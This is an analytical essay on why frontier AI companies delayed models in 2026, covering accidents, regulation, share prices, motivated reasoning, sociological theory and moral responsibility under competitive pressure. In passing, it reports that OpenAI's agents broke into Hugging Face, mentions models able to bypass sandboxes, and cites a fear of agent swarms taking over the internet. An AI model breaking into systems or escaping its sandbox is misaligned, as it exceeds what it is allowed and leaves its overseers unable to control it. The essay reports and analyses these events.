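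OpenAI's later trouble raising money is weaker evidence about why Altman postponed the offering. MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026) summarised a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut its target from $30 billion, at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. Investors doubted the valuation and the company's ability to raise cash. But this news came more than two months after the postponement. Some of the pressure came from Anthropic's lower-than-expected valuation in November, which Altman can't have been reacting to in September.

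Google's releases are harder to explain by exposure. Google had to admit to three break-ins, and then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Perhaps it felt little pressure because the public was occupied with OpenAI. Exposure could then still explain the releases, but a company's caution would depend only partly on what went wrong, and also on how much attention the accident got.

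Expected regulation explains the timing of these decisions less well. President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal within three days and called fear of AI a "hoax", according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* If companies had slowed down to prepare for federal rules, his response should have given them less reason to do so. But OpenAI then halted training and called off GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic disclosed its postponement a month later. The companies may still have expected rules from the states or a future Congress. Regulation explains the form of some measures better than their timing. For example, by waiting 14 days itself, Anthropic can show lawmakers how the rule it wants would work in practice.

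Employees had more direct influence on at least one decision. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns. But reporting worrying results is part of a researcher's job, and executives may have acted on the findings rather than given in to pressure from staff. Three days after calling off the rollout, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had criticised it or the industry. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they make it harder to believe that the company held the model back to please its safety staff.

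Anthropic's Amodei openly uses recruitment to spread good practice. When people join because of a responsible policy, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he claims that those companies nearly always become more interested in the policy. Mowshowitz quotes this in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi), and worries that some recruits praise a policy because they think it will help them get the job.

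If Amodei is right, a well-publicised delay could help Anthropic hire. The company had reason to want that help, because several prominent safety researchers had broken with it in recent months, and more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. The protest could not have caused the delay, which Anthropic had already disclosed in October, but it may have affected how prominently Amodei announced the delay.

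Amodei's account of his change of mind has some independent support. METR, which worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, found that the company's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though the figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times. Anthropic's use of AI probably accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that METR considered its evidence from staff very hard to interpret. Even so, the finding makes it more likely that Amodei believed what he wrote in September. The dates also fit his account, since he gave his reasons that month and the company had postponed its next training run by late October.

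However, waiting six weeks is a smaller sacrifice than we would expect from someone who thinks a swarm of agents could take over the internet within a year. Anthropic also released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay. David Sacks, who co-chairs a council that advises the president on technology, argued that Amodei should not run Anthropic if he truly believes that frontier AI could end humanity. Amodei answers that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that it is possible to build it safely. This position is consistent, but it also means that he has to change rather little despite holding a very alarming belief.

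Anthropic first explained the delay in its prospectus, which mentioned only the risk that someone would steal its weights. Stolen weights could be dangerous to the public, but the weights are also among Anthropic's most valuable assets, so even an executive with no interest in public safety would want to protect them. In November, Amodei added alignment work as a second reason, and its commercial value is less obvious. If Anthropic ends the delay once its security is good enough but before the alignment work is finished, that would suggest that protecting the weights mattered more.

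### Would the proposed rules hurt rivals more?

Critics of the essays think Amodei wants laws to do what Anthropic can't do by competing. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, who argued that only established companies can afford the lawyers such rules would require, so they would end up writing the rules and shutting others out. The New Indian Express connects this argument to the economist George Stigler, who argued in the 1970s that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit.

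Anthropic has lobbied for something much weaker than what Amodei describes in public. According to Tech Trenches, its draft federal bill would have limited state regulation and let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model. The department would have had to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Such a bill would be consistent with a company wanting to look responsible while limiting its own obligations.

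The November essay fits this explanation less well. Amodei now says that states should be free to go further than Congress in most areas, and that obeying a new AI law shouldn't protect developers from being sued. Both positions would expose Anthropic to costs. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes the company harshly, strongly agreed with both.

The waiting period would hurt whoever gains most from using new models in research. METR's finding suggests that Anthropic gains a lot, although nobody has published a comparable measurement for its rivals. Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days would erase much of any leader's advantage. Because the wait would hurt Anthropic if it were ahead, critics who accuse it of seeking an advantage need to show that it has fallen behind or that smaller companies would suffer more.

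Enforcement would be difficult in either case. The New Indian Express compares the proposal to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but left out underground tests because other countries couldn't reliably detect them. A data centre where a model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where a model is answering users' questions. A dishonest developer could therefore ignore the waiting rule while others obeyed it, and Anthropic would face that risk like every other developer.

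Even if critics are right about the legislation, their argument doesn't explain the delay, because postponing its own training doesn't restrict Anthropic's rivals. The delay could make Anthropic more persuasive in Washington, which may be why Amodei discussed it and the proposals in the same essay. But the company had decided on the delay more than a month earlier.

OpenAI's own accidents and the investigations that followed are probably enough to explain its pauses. Anthropic seems to have held back mainly because Amodei's view of the danger had changed and because the company wanted to protect valuable weights. Hopes for new rules and a better reputation among safety researchers explain much of the publicity.

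### Why did Anthropic's shares rise?

Anthropic's shares rose $14.57, or 15.9%, on 30 November and closed at $106.45. This gain does not by itself show that caution is profitable, or that Amodei delayed the model because he knew it would be.

MSCI, which compiles stock market indexes, was also adding Anthropic to its global indexes that day, so funds that track them had to buy the shares at the close. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI's Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reported that the share price had risen about 11% the previous Friday and was up more than 3% before Monday's opening. MarketWatch also mentioned an expected cybersecurity announcement. An automated summary, MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*, classed the delay as bad news and cited an analyst's estimate that Anthropic's annualised revenue could approach $89.1 billion by December, up from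 $81 billion at the end of October.

The shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened. Investors could already read the essay by then, yet more than half of the day's gain came later. That pattern fits buying ahead of the index change better than a sudden reaction to the delay. But joining an index doesn't guarantee a rise. SpaceX fell nearly 7% on the day it entered the Nasdaq 100, according to Mint's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq 100* (2026).

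Large share price movements were also common in those weeks. Anthropic sold its shares at $83. They opened at $111.50 on 19 November and fell to $73.85 six days later, according to *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026). By the Friday before the essay, they had risen 24% from that low, and on 3 December they rose another 8.3%. With a price this unstable, nobody can say how much of one day's change came from one announcement.

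The delay may have contributed to the rise in Anthropic's share price. CFi.CN's *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026), a Chinese market note, lists Amodei's safety proposals as a factor alongside the index change, favourable broker ratings and bargain hunting. The proposals had eased some investors' worries, according to the note. But investors had known about a delay since October, when Anthropic disclosed it in the prospectus. The essay gave more detail, but it also contained much else that investors could have reacted to.

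Even if the delay had caused the entire rise, we couldn't infer that Amodei wanted a higher share price, because his motive depends on what he expected when he decided. He decided before the shares were on the market, and Anthropic had just warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress and reduce revenue. According to CFi.CN, Amodei had also sold about $280 million of his shares in the offering at the issue price, so he missed the later gains on those, though he profited on paper from the much larger number he kept.

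Investors' calm is better evidence of the delay's cost. Ygal Arounian, an analyst at the brokerage Wedbush, expected no material effect on revenue and said that investors already allowed for short delays by Anthropic, though he warned that this could change if the company extended them. If a six-week delay costs as little as he thinks, it is weak evidence of either greed or self-sacrifice. Managers with quite different values would choose it, as in the invented example of a two-month wait.

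### Slowing down alone after all

For much of 2026, Anthropic argued that it shouldn't slow down by itself. In February, it gave this as one reason for dropping its commitment to pause. In June, according to Tech Trenches, it offered to slow down only if every rival did the same. Mowshowitz found the same condition in the company's prospectus in October, but by then Anthropic had already postponed a training run.

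Amodei still calls a general halt "infeasible and undesirable". Dianne Penn, a product executive at Anthropic, told CNBC that the company had called for "pacing, not pausing". A developer could refuse to stop for years while its rivals continued and, without contradicting itself, accept a delay short enough to keep it at the frontier.

But the arguments against acting alone also apply to a short delay, though less strongly. Rivals can still use the time to win customers, and Chinese developers can still catch up. In a model of a two-player race from a KU Leuven and Future of Life Institute preprint, described by The New Indian Express, the leader pauses under some conditions while the player behind speeds up to take advantage. The second player stops doing this when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, and restricting its supply of chips doesn't help. Amodei's September essay had three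 paragraphs about chips and one sentence about sharing information on incidents with China.

Anthropic must have judged that the safety work was worth the delay even if no other company delayed too. This weakens the general claim that a company can achieve nothing by slowing down alone, which was one of Anthropic's main reasons for abandoning its duty to pause. Anthropic also did more than its current policy requires when rivals are so close behind.

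Companies may have little room for such generosity. If Anthropic led the next company by three months, a six-week delay would use up almost half of that lead, and a second such delay would use up nearly all the rest. Amodei was probably right to call six weeks substantial by his industry's standards, but it is very little time to solve problems that he says researchers barely understand.

Outsiders also can't tell whether the delay is taking place. Tech Trenches observed that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and that the company alone will decide when the work is good enough. It accepts that Anthropic did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Evaluators working inside Anthropic could confirm more, but Mowshowitz reported in early December that developers weren't giving such evaluators all the access that employees have, partly to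 protect trade secrets.

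## Does the business shape what its decision-makers believe?

Amodei may have been sincere about why Anthropic delayed its next model. But he has led the company from the start, and he formed many of his views on rivals, risk and reasonable delays while raising money and competing for customers. If that experience gave him those views, then his acting on them doesn't refute a structural explanation of the delay and may only be the last step in one.

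This objection can hold even if every executive is honest. An executive whose job has shaped her beliefs isn't hiding what she knows the evidence suggests, as a dishonest one would, so we can infer little from her sincerity about where those beliefs came from.

### How convenient beliefs take hold

A company can fill its senior posts with people whose beliefs suit the business, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose a developer offers jobs to 100 researchers, half of whom think building frontier AI is justified and half of whom doubt it. If 30 supporters and 10 doubters accept, three-quarters of the recruits will be supporters. If the company then promotes one supporter in five and one doubter in ten, it will have six managers who support its strategy and one who doubts it, and swapping one manager for another would rarely change a decision. These numbers are invented, but they show how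 the effects of hiring and promotion can compound.

Selection can also skew what staff report about a company. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a post about why developers leave some safety work unpublished, quotes current and former OpenAI staff. Leo Gao, a researcher at the company, said that it publishes most of its research on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparable). He added that he doesn't feel pressured, but that an average colleague might if they tried to do his work. Steven Adler, who had left, recalled pushback on several projects. Both accounts could be right, but if people who mind the pushback tend to leave, a survey of those who remain will understate it.

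Money and status can also change what people conclude from evidence, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of students the same papers from a real lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Each first guessed what a judge who had read the same papers awarded, and could earn a small bonus for a close guess. The two then bargained over a settlement for real money.

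When students knew their roles before they read the case papers, the "motorcyclists" guessed about $18,600 more than the "drivers" on average, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles only after reading, the gap was about $6,900 and 6% of pairs failed to settle. The students had the same information and a reason to guess accurately, so knowing their side most likely changed how they read the case.

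In *Bribing the Self* (2020), Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues found a similar effect among advisers who earned commission for recommending one of two investments. The advisers were more biased if they learned about the commission before they evaluated the investments. Staff at AI developers are nearly always in that position, because they know which test result would allow a release before they see any. Karnofsky felt such pressure when Anthropic assessed its models, though he doesn't believe it led to an unreasonable judgement. A person biased in this way wouldn't expect to notice it. Companies could reduce the problem by asking people who don't know the launch date to interpret the tests, or by writing down beforehand what each result would mean.

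Daily work can change beliefs even when nobody stands to gain. *On closed-door AI safety research* reports that a former OpenAI policy researcher said it was much harder to publish a problem without also publishing a solution. It also cites a Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. A researcher may at first resent such rules, but after a few years of dropping unsolved problems from her drafts, she may come to think that a paper without a solution is unfinished.

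The timing of a belief helps show how someone acquired it. If a researcher held it before she applied for the job, the company may have selected her for it. If it strengthens when she receives shares and weakens when she sells them, money is a more likely cause. If it comes from habit, colleagues without shares should develop it too, and it should fade gradually after they leave. Nobody has published this kind of record for frontier developers, but a survey that followed the same employees for several years could produce one.

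The objection has two limits. First, a company's position doesn't determine what everyone in it believes. People with similar jobs and large shareholdings still disagree, as when some of Anthropic's safety staff publicly endorsed Coxon's warning. Second, a convenient belief can be true. An executive has commercial reasons to think that Chinese developers are close behind, and they may be. Her conviction is poor evidence of that, so we need to look at the Chinese developers' models instead.

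### Can people change an institution that formed them?

In the sociologist Anthony Giddens's theory of structuration, structure is "both the medium and the outcome" of human activity, as *The concept of structure* puts it. English grammar, for example, limits what its speakers can say but also lets them communicate, and it survives only because they keep using it. Giddens thought it was a mistake to treat society and the people in it as separate and opposed.

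An AI developer's customers may expect a new model each spring because the company released one last spring. Engineers plan their year around that date, and when they meet it, they give customers a reason to expect another release the next year. The launch calendar seems fixed to each employee, although it would disappear if enough of them stopped acting on it. Giddens (1984), in *Structuration Theory, Empirical Research and Social Critique*, insisted that people know a great deal about the conditions and consequences of what they do. On his view, the engineers understand much about their situation and still help to maintain the pressure they complain about.

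Margaret Archer objected that this merges structure and agency so thoroughly that nobody can study how much each contributes. Archer (1995) proposed separating them by time instead, and presented this as a direct challenge to Giddens. A structure exists before the actions that change it, and the changed structure comes after them. In a career interview, *Contributions to realist social theory* (Archer and Morgan, 2020), she illustrated this with the English and French school systems of the 1960s. Both consisted of schools, teachers and students, but England's was decentralised and France's was centralised. The teachers of the 1960s hadn't chosen either arrangement. Because England's system was decentralised, teachers there could start changes themselves, and the system changed gradually. In France, most change had to go through national politics, so it came in bursts.

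Her method fits the history of Anthropic's pause commitment well. Staff inherited the 2023 rule. Working under it led Karnofsky to argue for a different one, and everyone there has worked under the replacement since February 2026. We can say what people inherited and what they added at each date, which is much more informative than saying only that the policy and the staff shaped each other.

In *Structure, Agency and the Sociology of Education* (1999), Robert Archer made a related criticism of Giddens's idea that having agency means being able to do otherwise. Archer spent five months in a junior school that inspectors had judged seriously deficient. When local advisers later wrote a report on the school, the deputy head had half an hour to read it before the governors did. She could correct factual errors but couldn't challenge the advisers' judgements. She could have resigned, but that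 would have harmed her career, so saying that she "could have done otherwise" explains very little. The same is true of an AI researcher who disagrees with a release. To judge how much choice she had, we need to know what she would have lost by refusing.

*For "Central Conflation"* (Piiroinen, 2014) defends views like Giddens's and argues that individuals and society depend on each other too closely to belong to separate levels of reality. We don't have to settle that dispute here, because someone who doubts that structures exist apart from people can still record which contracts, rules and habits were in place before a decision and which came after it.

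If an institution shapes what its members want and can imagine, it is hard to see why any of them would try to change it. Organisation theorists call this the paradox of embedded agency. Part of the answer is that everyone belongs to more than one institution. A safety researcher also belongs to a scientific field, may be a parent, and often has friends at rival companies, and these ties give her other standards for judging her employer. Members can also hold a company to its promises, as OpenAI's dismissed researchers did when they urged it to admit outside monitors. Accidents, too, can make a routine that everyone took for granted look foolish.

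People shaped by a company often reject only part of its approach. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and built a company with different overseers and a different safety policy, but they kept the strategy of training ever-larger models. Several of them had worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI's early large language models.

### "If we don't build it, someone less careful will"

This argument is common among people at frontier developers and very convenient for their employers. It contains a prediction about rivals, which may be true or false, and a moral claim about what the prediction justifies. It also affects the industry when many companies believe it.

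The prediction that others will build these models anyway is hard to check. The journalist Karen Hao writes in her history of OpenAI that Amodei, who then worked there, wanted to train GPT-3 on 10,000 specialised chips at once, when a few dozen counted as large scale. He thought OpenAI should scale its models as fast as possible but not release them immediately. Hao concluded that no other company or investor put unlimited money into this approach until after ChatGPT came out in 2022. Google's leaders had declined a proposal from their head of research to pool the company's computing power for one giant model. Someone else would probably have built such models eventually, but perhaps years later. By 2026 the prediction is much easier to defend, partly because the early builders showed that the approach worked.

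Even if a careless rival exists, a careful company reduces the danger only if it takes the rival's place or changes how the rival behaves. In an invented example, a careless developer working alone has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, and a careful one has a 10% chance. If the careful company displaces the careless one, the risk falls from 20% to 10%. If both build, and their risks are independent, the total rises to 28%. With these numbers, joining lowers the overall risk only if the chance of displacing the rival is above about 44%.

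| If both companies build | Total risk | Chance of displacement needed for joining to help |
|---|---|---|
| The rival stays as careless as before (20%) | 28% | More than 44% |
| Competition makes the rival more careless (25%) | 32.5% | More than 56% |
| The rival copies the careful company's methods (10%) | 19% | None |

The bottom row is the best case for building, because the careful company helps even if it displaces nobody, but only if it shares what it learns. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests several commercial reasons a company might not share. For instance, a developer can win business customers by being the only safe supplier, and it may not want to publish a safeguard that it finds too expensive to use itself. The author found only anecdotal evidence that developers withhold research for such reasons, and thinks ordinary reasons such as lack of time probably explain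 most unpublished work. In late 2023, an Anthropic researcher told the author that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, though it didn't publish everything. A developer that justifies its existence by its influence on rivals has a particular duty to publish safety research even at a commercial loss.

"Someone else would have done it" fails as an excuse because everyone could use it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017) pointed out in *Designing Responsibility* that if it clears the person who acted, it also clears whoever would have replaced them, and so on, until nobody is responsible.

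"Someone less careful" is a stronger claim, because the speaker is saying the result was better than it would otherwise have been. Wikisum's *Thompson*, a set of student notes on his earlier work, gives the example of Gerstein, a Nazi officer who stayed in his post to keep out someone who would have done worse. Anyone who uses this defence should be able to name what they prevented. An AI company should be able to point to particular decisions in which it made a sacrifice that its likely replacement would have refused to make, rather than to a general reputation for caution.

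Some philosophers think the claim that a dangerous model will be built anyway leaves something out, even when it is true. The legal philosopher John Gardner distinguished between the effect people have on the world and their own participation in wrongs they can't prevent. A researcher could accept the claim and still object to helping build the model. This won't persuade someone who cares only about outcomes, but it explains why some people resign without expecting to slow development.

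Several experiments have tested what happens when everyone thinks they are replaceable. In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (2024), Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman set up markets in which each trade earned the traders money but cancelled a donation for measles vaccines. In one version, each person could trade a single unit, so refusing to trade reduced the harm. In another, any trader could supply the whole market, so someone else could make the trades that one person refused. Only 16% of participants in the first version tried to make trades that brought them tiny gains and did comparatively large harm, while 83% did in the second.

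The harm in the second market was just as great when the researchers put together groups of people whose moral preferences were all close to average, so a few selfish people taking over the market doesn't explain it. Participants also traded more when they were told that many people had traded in earlier sessions. Afterwards, people in the different markets considered the trading about equally inappropriate. They hadn't persuaded themselves that it was right, but most had apparently decided that refusing was pointless.

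AI developers only partly resemble that market. To the extent that they do, all of them could race even though none of them approves of racing, and replacing the least careful chief executive wouldn't help much. But there are few frontier developers, and no rival can instantly do everything that one of them declines to do, so each company's refusal makes some difference. In a third market, where participants could trade three units each but still had some individual influence, the figure was 32%.

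It isn't clear how far a strong moral norm would prevent this. In the working paper *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir reported that people didn't use the replacement excuse when a norm condemned the selfish action, but were more inclined to when no such norm existed. In the published version (2023), they wrote only that their data were consistent with this possibility. Participants in the measles experiment mostly agreed that taking the money was wrong, but many took it anyway. AI developers have no settled norm about which models are too dangerous to train, so we should expect the excuse to have plenty of influence there.

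Some executives argue that their company should stay in the AI race because a less careful company would otherwise take its place. An executive who believes this should welcome rules that would stop both companies. If she repeats the argument to her staff while lobbying against such rules, she probably wants to stay in the race for other reasons.

### Does pressure excuse a decision?

Releasing a model involves testers, managers who summarise the results, a committee that advises and a chief executive who decides. If the model then causes a disaster, each of them can point to the others. Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He argued that we should still ask whether each person's action or failure to act helped to cause the result, and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He thought it was a mistake to blame only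 the person at the top, or to blame the whole organisation and treat everyone in it alike.

Thompson argued that an action still counts as a cause if it would have been necessary had nobody else been ready to do the same. By that standard, a company's release of a model can pass the causal test even if a rival might have released a similar one anyway. He also recommended describing the outcome precisely. After an oil spill, investigators may not find anyone who caused "the damage to the environment", but they can find who skipped the usual precautions on a particular well. Similarly, someone decided how many days a particular AI test would last, even though nobody at one company is responsible for the AI race.

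When officials say they had no choice, they usually mean that they disliked all their options. Thompson borrowed Aristotle's example of a sea captain in a storm who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. We shouldn't blame the captain for the lost cargo unless he could have saved the ship by throwing away only half of it. An AI executive is likewise responsible for choosing among the options she had. Competition may rule out a six-month delay but still allow two more weeks of testing or a release to fewer customers.

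The captain's responsibility may also depend on why the ship was in that storm with so much cargo. Similarly, an executive who signed computing contracts knowing they would make a pause unaffordable can't fully excuse her decision not to pause by citing their cost. A successor who inherited the contracts has a better excuse for the same decision.

Ignorance is also a limited excuse, because executives can be at fault without foreseeing the exact accident. Thompson thought they were at fault if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, as they are when staff have strong incentives to finish quickly. OpenAI's leaders may not have imagined that their agents would break into Hugging Face, but the year before, their own framework had included a warning about models that could bypass sandboxes.

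The harder pressure makes it to act better, the more it reduces blame, but it removes blame entirely only if no tolerable alternative existed. Some of the remaining responsibility belongs to people who could have reduced the pressure, including directors, investors and legislators. Thompson accepted that even after blame is shared out this way, a catastrophe may be far worse than everyone's faults combined. He proposed appointing named people to find and correct dangerous arrangements before an accident, so that everyone would know whom to hold responsible if they failed. Those people must be independent and also know the organisation well, but these requirements conflict because the best information often comes from friends inside. The outside evaluators whom OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to admit will have the same difficulty.

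Thompson also criticised investigators who avoid naming anyone. The 9/11 Commission said it aimed to learn lessons, not to assign individual blame, and one of its co-chairs later explained that a list of culprits would have split the commission. Thompson thought this gave future officials worse guidance, since individual officials can't learn what to do differently from a lesson about "the system". Companies that publish reports on their own accidents have even more reason to prefer such lessons.

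### How far to trust insiders

Judging any of this requires knowing what people believed and what options they saw. Most of that information comes from the people involved, and each kind of account has its own weaknesses.

| Account | Why it is useful | What it is likely to distort |
|---|---|---|
| Documents written at the time | They show what people knew before they knew the outcome | Authors may write to persuade or to protect themselves, and discuss the most sensitive matters elsewhere |
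| Sworn testimony | Witnesses risk punishment for lying, and opposing lawyers can question them | Memories fade, and witnesses mostly answer what the lawyers ask |
| Statements against interest | The speaker has something to lose by making them | A small admission can win trust for a larger claim, and the speaker may have a less visible interest |
| Memoirs | They connect events that other records leave separate | Hindsight makes authors look more important and far-sighted than they were |
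| Leavers' essays | Authors know the company and no longer need its approval | Authors may dwell on what made them leave, and their knowledge goes out of date |
| Company posts | They give dates and commitments that outsiders can check later | Companies leave out internal disagreements and describe forced decisions as principled ones |

These accounts are most useful when one can correct another. Sutskever's testimony showed how little of his memo about Altman he had checked. Without that testimony, the memo might have looked like the best evidence available because it was written at the time. Murati was the memo's main source, so later reports that repeat her allegations don't independently confirm it.

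Former employees' views vary more than the stereotype of the angry ex-employee suggests. *On closed-door AI safety research* quotes Calvin French-Owen's *Reflections on OpenAI* (July 2025), which says that the company paid more attention to safety than its critics might guess. He added that it focused more on practical risks, such as abuse and self-harm, than on theoretical ones, and that it should publish more of its work. Remarks that don't help an author's case are often the most credible. Coxon accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, so we have good reason to believe him when he said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors.

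OpenAI used to demand that departing staff promise not to criticize the company, so the lack of public complaints before May 2024 is weak evidence that people were content. Current employees may keep quiet to protect their jobs, and their silence has been harder to interpret since the dismissals of October 2026.

Insiders are generally more reliable about events than about their own motives. Karnofsky can say when he began arguing against the pause commitment, and colleagues or emails could confirm it. His reasons are much harder to check, even for him. The students who misjudged the motorcyclist's case would probably have sworn in good faith that their guesses were fair. An oath discourages lying but doesn't reduce self-deception, so what someone predicted, recorded or gave up before the outcome was known deserves more weight than their later explanation.
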